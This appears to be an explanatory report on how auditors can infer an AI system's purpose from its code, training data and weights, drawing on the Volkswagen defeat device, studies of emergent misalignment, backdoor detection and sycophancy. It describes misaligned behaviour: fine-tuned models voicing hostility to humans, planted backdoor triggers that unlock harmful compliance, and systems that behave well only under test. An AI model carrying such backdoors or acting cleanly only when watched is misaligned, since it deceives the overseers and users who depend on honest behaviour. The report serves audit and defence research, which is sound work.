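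The mechanism was in a part of the software labelled "customer-specific acoustic condition", a name that suggests engine noise. When the engine started, the software checked some temperatures and the air pressure, and almost any normal start passed. It then used its test settings until the car's driving ruled out a test. To check this, the software compared the distance covered with pairs of stored curves, which gave an upper and a lower limit for each moment. Once the car had gone outside the limits of every pair, the software switched to its normal driving settings. Starting with the test settings was safe for a cheat, because using them outside a test only made the car run cleaner for a while.

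The researchers wrote a program called CurveDiff to find such checks by static analysis. It did not depend on the names in the software, and worked as follows:

1. It found every call to a standard function that reads a value from a stored curve. Engine software uses this function constantly, so a call alone meant nothing.
2. It looked for pairs of calls that used the same input, the time, but different curves, and whose results served as the lower and upper limits for another value, the distance.
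3. It extracted the numbers that defined the two curves.
4. It converted the official test schedules from speeds into distances and checked whether each schedule fitted between the curves. It ignored the last 10% of a schedule, since some checks stopped shortly before the end.

Contag and colleagues ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images, copies of the software in a car's engine controller. It successfully analysed 924, typically in under two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406. In 333 of those, at least one of the curve checks was active.

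Unlike a call to DeepFace, this branch of the code reveals its purpose. The curves follow official test schedules, and it is very hard to think of a reason why software for controlling engine noise would need them. The researchers similarly call such a match "hard to refute". In terms of the earlier formula for overlapping distributions, almost no legitimate engine controller would contain one.

After finding the match, the auditor still has to show what the car does with the information, because a car can have an innocent reason to recognise a test bench. For example, it may need to keep its stability control from reacting when two wheels spin and the other two stand still. In at least 268 of the images, the acoustic condition could change how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated, which affects nitrogen oxide emissions. The stored settings confirmed that it did so in 247 of those images.

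A later refinement makes an innocent explanation still less plausible. By December 2014, some software for the Passat had an added steering-wheel check and looser curves, one of which matched ten test schedules. For those curves, the software ruled out a test if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second. Cars on rollers drive straight ahead, so the check makes sense as a way to recognise a laboratory. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions at the time.

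The method has limits that matter for AI. The researchers knew what they were looking for, because Volkswagen had admitted using the device and earlier analysts had described parts of it. They also had technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. When they examined a Fiat 500X, they found no curve checks. Reading the documentation by hand, they found a timer that made the car clean one of its catalysts less often once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, about as long as a standard test. CurveDiff was not designed to find timers, and a timer is weaker evidence because there are legitimate reasons for an engine to behave differently as it warms up. In this case, it helped that the documentation called one set of rules "homologation", meaning official approval, and the other "real driving".

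The law also helped, because a regulator does not have to prove why a manufacturer installed a defeat device. The American definition covers equipment that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving, with exceptions such as protecting the car from damage. The branch matched to the test schedule clearly showed intent, although the rule did not require proof of it.

The closest AI equivalent would be an image generator that turns on its content filter only for known testers' accounts. An auditor who found that branch in the code could be about as confident about its purpose as Contag and colleagues were. Staff monitoring has no official schedule to compare the code with, so the auditor of the emotion product will rarely get evidence this clear.

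### Tasks and settings that are not in the repository

All of these methods depend on the purpose leaving some trace in the files, which may not happen with a general AI agent. The code of such an agent is mostly a loop that takes a task in ordinary language, prompts a language model to choose the next step, runs a tool such as a web browser or a database query, and repeats until the task is done. A manager could give the agent a folder of webcam recordings and ask it to rank the staff by cheerfulness, and a colleague could use the same agent to book a flight. The repository would be identical in both cases, so an auditor could not tell from reading it that the agent had been used to rank staff.

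The auditor can still read the list of tools and permissions, which normally limits what an agent can do. An agent without access to video cannot analyse faces in it. But if the agent may write and run its own programs, it can install DeepFace when a task requires it, so the dependency list doesn't show everything it can do. Saved task templates are worth looking for because companies often store the instructions they use every week, whereas one-off requests are recorded only in logs, if at all.

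Settings that a program loads while it runs cause a similar problem, as the car software shows. Bosch wrote the code for the engine controllers, and the carmakers adjusted it for each model by setting stored constants. In 73 of the 406 images with a potential defeat device, the constants disabled every curve check. The researchers could tell these images from the other 333 only because each firmware image contained the constants along with Bosch's code.

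An online product often keeps each customer's settings on a server. The emotion company might ship its product with the appraisal connection switched off, then turn it on remotely for call centres. Bui and colleagues cite a similar problem as a reason to run apps instead of only reading their code, since a server can determine during use where an app sends its data. An auditor of the emotion product should ask for every customer's settings and the dates they changed. The auditor should also compare the repository with the version customers actually run, because the company might hand over outdated code by mistake or prepare a clean copy for the audit.

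## Reading the training and fine-tuning data

The emotion product's code passes each video frame to a model, which returns scores. The training data are the best record of what the developers trained those scores to mean. Suppose the company gives the auditor a folder of 30,000 pictures of faces and a spreadsheet that lists an emotion for each picture.

### Labels

The spreadsheet is strong evidence on one element of the workplace ban, whether the system is meant to infer emotions. Hardly anyone would pay people to label 30,000 faces as angry, sad or happy without wanting a program that tells those emotions apart. If the company trained its model on this folder, it trained the model to infer emotions from faces.

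But the company would need the same labels whether it was building for therapists or call-centre managers, so auditors cannot tell from the labels which customers it had in mind.

Labels can still contradict the company's account. If the product displays a "fatigue" score, which the ban would not cover, the auditor should read the instructions given to the people who labelled the pictures. If the company asked them "How fed up does this person look?", the model learned to infer an emotion, even though the product displays the result as fatigue. Occasionally a label fits only one setting. For example, "needs coaching before next shift" suggests a workplace and would be hard to explain in a product for therapists.

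### Selection

Auditors can often learn more about the intended customer from the choice of pictures than from the labels. A general collection of faces from the web could be used for almost any product. If a third of the pictures show people with headsets in front of office partitions, someone probably sought them out. The reason may still be innocent. Therapists who work by video also need software that works with headsets and poor lighting, and developers often use whatever footage they can get.

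The auditor should therefore ask how the company selected the pictures and inspect the supply contracts, the filtering script and a sample of the pictures the script removed. A script that keeps only frames from calls with customers has no obvious use in a therapy product. The auditor should examine the test set, which developers hold back to measure accuracy, in the same way, because a sensible developer tests a product under the conditions it expects customers to use it in.

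Auditors can infer much less about a developer's purpose from the general data used to train a large language model than from its fine-tuning data. Developers train such models on trillions of words, mostly from the web, so a few pages about monitoring staff are no evidence of a plan to monitor anyone. A fine-tuning dataset is far smaller, and somebody chose it to change the model in a particular way, so the auditor should concentrate on what it adds to the general data. An auditor who finds no specialised data still can't rule out a prohibited use, because a general model that can describe pictures may be able to infer emotions without further training.

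### The same insecure code with a different request

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which users asked for ordinary code and the assistant gave them code with security flaws without warning them. *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

*人工知能* (2026), a Nature Asia press summary in Japanese, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after fine-tuning. The model also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

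*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two datasets that the original study used for comparison. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users explicitly request it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing examples to students in a secure coding class. Neither dataset made the models misbehave broadly. Betley's team suggested that in the classroom version a model can explain the assistant's answers without assuming malice.

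If a company gave an auditor only the assistant's answers, the files from the harmful dataset and the classroom dataset would be identical, and nobody could tell from them which of the two models would turn hostile. If the company also included the requests, a careful reader could tell the datasets apart in a minute.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this effect into a technique. They added one sentence to the training data as a system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and left it out when they tested the model. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its broad misbehaviour fell sharply. In a simpler test, they trained a model only on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They attribute this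 to the added sentence making the behaviour less surprising, so that training changes the model's general character less. These datasets need not be large; one variant used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code.

Later work showed that reframing the data hides some of the misbehaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom dataset and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they worded the questions like a teacher preparing class materials, the average rate rose to 7.1%, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. The added system prompts left similar triggers, and sometimes even a prompt with the opposite meaning set off the behaviour. Two papers propose ways to leave fewer triggers. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the added prompt with an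 adapter, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the prompt to only some of the examples and gives the clean ones a variety of other prompts.

The percentages are less precise than they look. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a misalignment rate depends on which model judges the answers, what threshold the researchers set and which questions they ask.

An auditor should therefore ask for complete training examples, including system prompts and user messages, exactly as the model received them. In the emotion product, this matters more for the language model that writes the summaries than for the face model, which probably received only pictures and labels and so could not have learned from a note elsewhere in the folder. A classroom request affects the model whether or not a class exists, so it is evidence of what the model learned. It is weak evidence of what the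 developer wanted, because anyone can type one.

An auditor who reads complete examples also learns which situations to test. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code. An auditor who had seen the code in the data would know to try that. Reading the data cannot replace testing, however, because training data can pass an automated screen and still make a model misaligned, as *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed.

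### Checking that the company used the data it disclosed

So far the auditor has taken the company's word that the folder is what it trained on. A company with something to hide would hand over the web pictures and leave out the call-centre footage. The available checks need different things:

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Signed training record | A platform that recorded the training as it happened | The files are the ones that the platform recorded |
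| Replay | The data, the code, saved copies of the weights from during training, and suitable hardware | The disclosed data produce the recorded weights |
| Cryptographic proof | A proof that the developer generated from the training run | The same, possibly without seeing the data |
| Dataset inference | A suspected collection, similar data that the model never saw, and usually the model's probabilities | The developer trained on the collection |
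| Membership inference | One suspected item, the model's probabilities, and ideally a similar model trained without the item | The developer trained on that item |

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that trains a model for a developer and signs a record of the run. The record contains a hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The platform supports image classifiers, so it could in principle cover the emotion product, but only if the company had used it from the start.

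### Replaying the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a check for ordinary training runs, which they call proof-of-training-data. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer computes a random seed from the dataset. The seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single character in the data would change the whole order, so the developer cannot easily invent another dataset later that fits the same weights.
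2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It later gives the auditor the checkpoints, the data and the code.
3. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the examples that supposedly came just before it, because models briefly overfit to what they have just seen.
4. The auditor repeats suspicious parts of the training and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint, allowing for small differences between machines.

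For step 3, the researchers measure how well a checkpoint *W* has memorised an example *d* as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on unseen examples) − (loss on *d*),

where the loss is higher the worse the model predicts the text. On average, *M* peaked at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on the example. Testing 1% of the data in this way adds about 1.3% to the computing cost of the original training, not counting step 4. They tried the method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on models with up to a billion.

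The method is good at exposing invented checkpoints and examples that the developer only pretended to use. Undisclosed extra data, the likelier trick in a purpose audit, are harder to find. Step 3 cannot reveal them because the auditor does not have them to test, but Step 4 sometimes can. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added 5% of different data to one part of the training, and repeating that part gave measurably different weights. They acknowledge, however, that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would go undetected. This is a serious gap because a few thousand examples of insecure code can change a model substantially.

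Part of the problem is that auditors who replay a training step have to allow for small differences in the result, which could conceal a few extra examples. These differences arise because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different total, and different chips use different orders. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every calculation, so that any training step gives exactly the same result on many kinds of hardware and auditors no longer need this allowance. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens this way, which cost about five times as much as optimised training. No ordinary machine could replay the whole run, so many auditors would have to share the work.

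Fine-tuning runs are much shorter. In Xia, Xu and Wang's *ReplayAudit* (2026), the developer seals its records of a LoRA fine-tuning run before it learns which steps the auditor will replay. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s* at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. With 200 steps, of which five are false, ten checks give a 23% chance. To reach 90%, the auditor would need 74 checks.

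The system checks steps with unusual records more often. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. When the false steps did not look unusual, the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Their audit does not cover harmful data that the developer declares honestly, so a seller that openly lists call-centre footage would pass, and the auditor would still have to decide what the footage implies about the system's purpose.

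Replay requires the developer to show its data to someone. Cryptographic proofs could avoid this, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a proof of which data batches a developer used. *OVIG* (mid-2026) still describes such proofs as too computationally demanding and difficult for routine training of large models.

### Looking for traces of the data in the finished model

If the company kept no usable records, the auditor can test the model itself using membership inference. This method works because language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, but they also assign high probabilities to any text that is easy to predict.

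Early successes at recognising training data were misleading. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) examined a method that had an AUC of about 0.7 on Wikipedia articles, meaning that a randomly chosen training article scored higher than a randomly chosen unseen one about 70% of the time. All the unseen articles in that test were newer. When the researchers compared articles from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. Stronger methods also struggle. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings, even though the researchers trained many comparison models.

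The clearest measurement of how well tests can detect whether a model trained on a document comes from *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, but added one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They compared the result with the official model, a nearly perfect comparison because its training data was otherwise identical. Even so, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, their main test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once. A refined score caught 8.8%. At the 3.8% rate, if one in ten suspected documents had been in the training data, only about 30% of the flagged documents would have been in it.

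Whole collections are much easier to detect than single documents, because weak signals from many documents add up. With the same comparison model, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. With only a published earlier checkpoint for comparison, they needed 87 pairs.

Dataset inference applies this idea without requiring matched pairs. Maini and colleagues take about 1,000 passages from the suspected collection and similar passages that the model cannot have seen. They use half of the passages to learn which membership tests work on this kind of text, then test whether the scores of the two groups differ in the other half. The method correctly identified the training data in every part of a large public collection with no false positives, at a fairly lenient 10% significance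 level. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that needs only the model's text output, but it also requires unseen data for comparison.

Fine-tuning data matter most for inferring a system's purpose, and they should be easier to detect than general training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuned models are much more exposed to membership inference because developers fine-tune on far less data and often repeat it several times. LoRA may reduce this exposure.

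These tests can show that a developer used certain data, but they usually cannot show that the developer did not use it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes using fingerprints of the model's state at each training step as evidence that data was not used, but this again requires the developer to cooperate during training. The auditor must also already have the suspected data, unless an adapter's weights reveal the subject of its training data.

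In the emotion case, if a call centre once let the seller use its recordings, it could give the auditor those recordings and others from the same cameras that the seller never received. The figures above come from language models, so the auditor would first have to try the test on face models with known training data. If the auditor then found that the seller had trained on the recordings, they could ask why a company that sells only to therapists had left them out of the folder.

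## Reading the model weights

Often an auditor has no suspected dataset to test for. Suppose the emotion company's session summaries come from a public language model plus an adapter that the company trained, and the company says it has deleted the training data. The auditor has the adapter, a file with millions of numbers and no text, and wants to know whether the company trained it on therapy notes or staff appraisals.

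Researchers have had some success with questions like this one. To use their results, an auditor has to distinguish between what a model was trained on, what it tends to do, and what someone intends to use it for. Weights can be decent evidence of the broad subject of the training data and less consistent evidence of behaviour, but they contain no information about a customer's plans.

### From an adapter to a prediction

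A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, or matrices. Fine-tuning changes each matrix slightly, and the difference

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base)

contains everything that fine-tuning changed there. With a LoRA adapter there is no need to subtract, because the file already holds the difference in a compressed form, Δ*W* = (α/*r*)*BA*. Here *B* has only *r* columns, *A* has only *r* rows, and α is a scaling constant. The number *r* is the adapter's rank. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and a rank of 16, the adapter stores 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

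Nobody can tell the subject just by looking at these numbers, so researchers use statistics. They fine-tune the same base model many times on datasets whose subjects they know, reduce each adapter to a short list of features, and train a classifier to predict the subject from the features. One feature is how much each layer changed. Any Δ*W* splits into separate directions, each with a *singular value* σ that measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the layer in that direction. The overall size of the change is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). The classifier learns how these changes differ between subjects. For example, medical text might mostly change the late layers, while program code might change all of them about equally.

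If the classifier is trained and tested on adapters from the same medical dataset, it can succeed by recognising the dataset, without having learned anything about medical text in general. For a fair test, the researcher holds back every adapter from one dataset, trains the classifier on the rest, uses it to predict the subject of the held-back adapters, and repeats this for each dataset. This nearly always matches an auditor's situation, since the company's own data won't be among the training examples.

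### Thirty-six adapters and five subjects

Rane (2026) ran this test at all three levels of access in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*. Rane fine-tuned one small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, twice on each of 18 public datasets, producing 36 adapters. The datasets covered medicine, program code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Only the data and the random starting point differed between training runs, except that one adapter saw somewhat more text. Rane fixed the scoring procedure before training any adapters.

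For white-box access, Rane summarised each adapter in 48 numbers based on the size and singular values of its weight changes. For grey-box and black-box access, each fine-tuned model answered 200 deliberately neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." The grey-box features were 78 numbers that described the model's activations layer by layer. The black-box features covered the length and vocabulary of the answers, how uncertain the model was about each word, and a numerical summary of the answers' meaning.

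| Access | Correct subject, unseen dataset | 95% interval | Correct dataset, out of 18 known ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15 of 36 (42%) | 19% to 64% | 100% |
| Activations | 22 of 36 (61%) | 42% to 81% | 100% |
| Outputs | 23 of 36 (64%) | 42% to 86% | 94% |
| Guessing | 20% | | 6% |

The intervals are wide because they are based on only 18 datasets. Each dataset counts as one unit, since two adapters trained on the same text are hardly independent. With these intervals, the result for weights is consistent with guessing, and Rane advises against treating it as established.

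The last column shows why the fair test was necessary. A classifier that had seen one adapter from a dataset nearly always recognised the other. In a pilot, Rane held back only one adapter per dataset and got 100% accuracy on subjects. A control with shuffled labels then showed that the classifier was recognising datasets rather than subjects.

Rane had expected weights to be the most informative and outputs the least, but the results did not support this. One explanation is that a subject affects what a model writes more than it affects the size of the changes to its weights. Rane thinks it more likely that the 48 numbers summarized the weights poorly, because they record how large the changes were but not their directions. The numbers were also unreliable when the adapters' rank changed. When Rane trained ten more adapters with a rank of 8 or 64 instead of 16, the classifier that used weights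 got three right and labelled every rank-64 adapter as medical, apparently because the rank alone had shifted the statistics. The classifier that used outputs got eight right.

The auditor of the emotion company could do as well with an ordinary account as with the weights, since the black-box accuracy stayed at 64% using text alone, without the figures for the model's uncertainty. But the classifiers mixed up the closer subjects even though all five were far apart. From activations, the classifier labelled four of the eight medical models as creative writing and three of the eight creative ones as medical, presumably because both kinds of data are English prose. Therapy notes and staff appraisals are more alike than medicine and fiction, so they would probably be harder to tell apart. The classifier also has to choose one of its five subjects, so it would assign even an adapter about chess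 to one of them.

Recognising a known dataset may be the more practical use. If a call centre admitted giving its appraisals to the company, the auditor could fine-tune a few adapters on similar appraisals and check whether the company's adapter resembled them. The auditor may not need the exact documents. Rane trained a third adapter for each dataset on a fresh sample of mostly different examples, and the classifiers still identified the dataset at least 98% of the time. But they chose among only 18 datasets, and all the adapters were trained with the same recipe. The auditor would not know the company's recipe.

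### Models with a common ancestor

Rane used a single base model throughout, and a shared starting point can make weights much easier to read. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of 500 small image classifiers. Each model had learned to distinguish 25 out of 50 kinds of picture, and a simple linear classifier predicted which 25 from the model's weights. In the first group, all the models had started from the same briefly trained network, and the linear classifier was right 84% of the time. In the second, each model had started from its own random numbers, and the linear classifier was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

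The likely reason is that training adjusts a network without rearranging it. The number in a given position has much the same function in two models that started from the same weights, so a classifier can compare them position by position, but it may have unrelated functions in models that started from different random weights. When the researchers added models from three other ancestors to the training examples, accuracy fell from 84% to 72%.

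They then built a more elaborate classifier, called ProbeX, and tested it on far more models than Rane had. It multiplies one layer's weights by a set of test vectors and learns which products go with which training data. Part of the test used adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each trained on five to ten pictures of one category. ProbeX learned to match the weights to written descriptions, so it could identify categories for which it had seen no adapters. Given 30 such categories, mostly animal breeds, it chose the right one 90% of the time. With 150, it was right about half the time, whereas random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

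These figures are much better than Rane's 42%, but the comparison isn't fair. ProbeX learned from thousands of adapters and used the full weights of a layer, and pictures of one dog breed may leave a clearer trace than a mixed collection of medical questions. Still, the figures support Rane's suspicion that weights contain more information about the training data than 48 summary numbers can capture.

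The method appeals to auditors of image generators because it doesn't produce any images. A platform that suspected some of its adapters of generating abuse images could in principle sort them without generating any. It is not known whether a classifier that works on dog breeds would also work on these adapters, and training one would require examples that few people may lawfully hold.

The method also needs a known ancestor. ProbeX works only on model families it has trained on. Training it for a new family takes under ten minutes, but somebody has to collect or produce the labelled fine-tunes first. Doing this for a few large families would cover many models, because Horwitz and colleagues found that 20 families accounted for half of the roughly 250,000 models they examined on Hugging Face, the main public repository. The emotion company's summary adapter probably belongs to a large family.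 Its face model may not, and if the company trained that model from random weights, the auditor has nothing to compare it with.

Running the models is another way to make them comparable. Rane describes a 2025 method called Delta Activations, which feeds generic prompts to a fine-tuned model and its base and records the difference between their last-layer activations. Among adapters for models with 7 to 9 billion weights, this method grouped those trained on similar subjects, while raw weights and summaries of the models' answers grouped them poorly. Rane's classifier, however, did well with such summaries, probably because it was given the subjects to look for, whereas grouping without labels picks up whatever varies most.

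### Asking a language model to read the numbers

All these methods require a collection of comparable models with known training data. In November 2026, a paper seemed to offer a way around this requirement. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as plain text and asked what each network did. Given 17,253 numbers and no tools, Astra correctly answered with 99% confidence that one network played the video game Breakout. It also named the games that three other networks played.

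If this worked in general, an auditor could paste the face model's weights into an LLM and ask what the model is for. Other researchers replied within days. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, pointed out that the prompt labelled the network's inputs, with names such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that each input belonged to one square of the playing board. Three lines of Python turn the first layer into a heatmap in which a person can see Breakout's paddle along the bottom edge. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, noted that the original report's eight experiments were not equally strong, since some rested on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers.

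Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the game test and got the same result. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so both models were using the weights. The researchers then trained networks on three games of their own. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits a mole by walking to it and choosing the "do nothing" action. In all three attempts Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game the player was an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shot at it. Astra described the layout almost perfectly, but it did not identify the ship as the one shooting and called the game Frogger.

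Astra missed the part an auditor would care about. Knowing where the objects are on the board, like knowing that the emotion product looks at faces, doesn't tell an auditor what the system is for.

A replication with Claude Opus 5.5 separated reading the weights from guessing more thoroughly. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained networks to play four Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial layout to turn into a heatmap. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It found the bytes with the largest weights and, in many cases, matched them to published memory maps of the games that it remembered. It did this for Pong and Breakout but failed every time on Ms. Pac-Man, where it found the important bytes but recalled no map that fitted.

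Kundu also tested Claude on networks for four simple control tasks, adding unused inputs and outputs so that all four had the same shape. That shape happened to be the normal one for one of the tasks, landing a spacecraft, and Claude gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu chose another shape, Claude mostly named a different benchmark that happened to have the new shape. It was right in all seven attempts in which it noticed that some inputs were unused, and wrong in the other 21. In another test, Claude examined the middle layers of three language models trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, and answered "English" all 15 times. It did, however, recognise all ten untrained networks as untrained.

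*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several language models on 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing, writing or compressing weights. The best models could read small networks and write working ones but could not repair language models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 overall.

### The label-permutation control

The bluntest demonstration that a correct answer can come from memory is an experiment by Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. It used CIFAR-10, a famous collection of small pictures in ten categories. By convention, a network trained on it has ten numbered outputs, with vehicles at 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at 2 to 7. The control works as follows:

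1. Ahmed trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. It was right about 82% of the time.
2. In a fresh session without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 received all the weights as text, with no names for the dataset or the categories. It answered "CIFAR-10" with 90% confidence. Part of its evidence was real, since the weights of the last layer do separate the four vehicle outputs from the six animal ones.
3. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that airplane, automobile, ship and truck sat at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This is like changing the numbers on the doors of a building. The network computes exactly what it did before, and with the labels renumbered to match, its accuracy was unchanged.
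4. Another fresh session received the renumbered weights and the same question.
5. Ahmed compared the answer with the true categories. Claude had found the group at 2, 4, 5 and 7, so it had read the numbers. But it concluded that the groups matched the standard order, and it interpreted the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse, the animals that normally have those numbers. All nine pairs of categories that it interpreted were wrong.

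A reader who had followed the calculation from the pixels to the outputs would not have needed the conventional order. Claude had supplied the names from memory. Ahmed ran the renumbered version only once, so this is a clear example and not a measured error rate, but the other tests support the same conclusion. Claude mistook a network trained on fast-food photographs for a CIFAR-10 network. It was 70% confident that a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy dealt with animal photographs, and it labelled the output for trees "frog".

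Claude was much better at arithmetic on individual layers. It worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three rounds of adjustment. Certain stored averages start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value in each round, so values near 0.9³ = 0.729 indicated three rounds. An auditor might use the same reasoning to check a company's claim that it had trained a model for weeks. Claude was also working under hard conditions, since nobody could trace 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. Ahmed mentions Weight Oracles, language models that other researchers trained to read weights and supplied with outside computation. They predicted what small networks do with up to 99% accuracy.

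The control takes almost no effort, and an auditor can borrow it. DeepFace sorts expressions into seven emotions, so a face model with seven outputs will look like an emotion classifier before anyone reads the weights. If a language model assigns "angry" to the first output, the auditor can renumber the outputs and ask again in a new session. If "angry" stays with the first number instead of moving with the weights, the label came from convention and is not evidence about this product.

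### Looking for what a model tends to do

A model can behave differently from what its training data suggests. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows how large this difference can be, with a method that uses the weights to detect behaviour. The method subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and takes the 20 directions with the largest singular values from each of two matrices per layer. It then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and records the range of alignment between its activations and each direction. It flags any later input whose alignment falls outside that range, because something that fine-tuning changed is then unusually active.

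They tested this on models with a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that only a secret trigger switches on, in this case complying with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations and fewer than 1% of harmless ones. In the ninth it flagged 67% of triggered conversations, which the researchers attribute to a trigger made of words that also appeared in ordinary conversations. On three models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge of a subject, it flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about that subject.

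The method can also help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan fed a million conversations to three public models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and used another language model to summarise what the conversations at the extremes of each direction had in common. Qwen had 26 directions related to emojis, while the others had one or two. Given prompts that might call for emojis, Qwen used them in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which the researchers had not expected.

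OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so the researchers could check their findings against the source. Material about Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the data they sampled and left three directions, while political material made up 2% to 4% and left none. An auditor who finds no trace of a subject therefore cannot conclude that the developer didn't train on it. The limitation is worse for a backdoor, because the trigger has to appear in the conversations. The auditor of the emotion company would need to give the model some staff appraisals to have much chance of finding a direction for them.

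In other exercises, a language model had to identify which of two models was the unusual one, usually with little more than the weights. Random guessing would be right half the time. Two of these exercises concern sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever answer the user suggests.

| Exercise | What the language model could use | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues: find the sycophantic model (Astra) | Weights | 0 of 4 |
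| The same | Weights, and attention patterns on its own prompts | All 3 pairs |
| Kundu: find the sycophantic model (Claude) | Weights and vocabulary, with Python | 6 of 6 |
| The same | The above, and attention patterns on its own prompts | 6 of 6 |
| Goworek and colleagues: find the model poisoned throughout training (Astra) | Weights as text | 10 of 10 |
| The same, poisoned by later fine-tuning (Astra) | Weights as text | 7 of 10 |
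| The same, malicious adapter next to a harmless one (Astra) | Weights as text | 23 of 32 |
| The same, adapter with a backdoor (Astra) | Weights as text | 13 of 32, and 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

Some of these scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Random guessing would get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time. Kundu tested only three pairs of models, twice each in each condition, and the two attempts on a pair were not really independent.

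Astra often gave wrong reasons for right answers. The model poisoned throughout training wrote gibberish when given a secret keyword. Astra found that some very rare tokens showed signs of training in one model but not the other, and identified them as the trigger, but they had more probably appeared in the gibberish. It did not find the real keyword in any run. When it picked out a malicious adapter, which made a model lie or run a scam, it could not describe what the adapter did. An auditor with such a result could report that one file looked abnormal, but not that it was dangerous or why.

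In Kundu's test, access to attention patterns, which show what earlier text a model draws on as it writes, improved Claude's explanations more than its scores. From the weights, Claude found parts of the network that copied answer labels such as "A" or "B" unusually strongly, and reasoned that a sycophantic model would need to copy the user's suggestion. It chose the right model every time, but the parts it named failed Kundu's check on 200 new prompts. With the attention patterns, it named parts that passed the check in all six runs. These parts attended to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic models but not in the honest ones.

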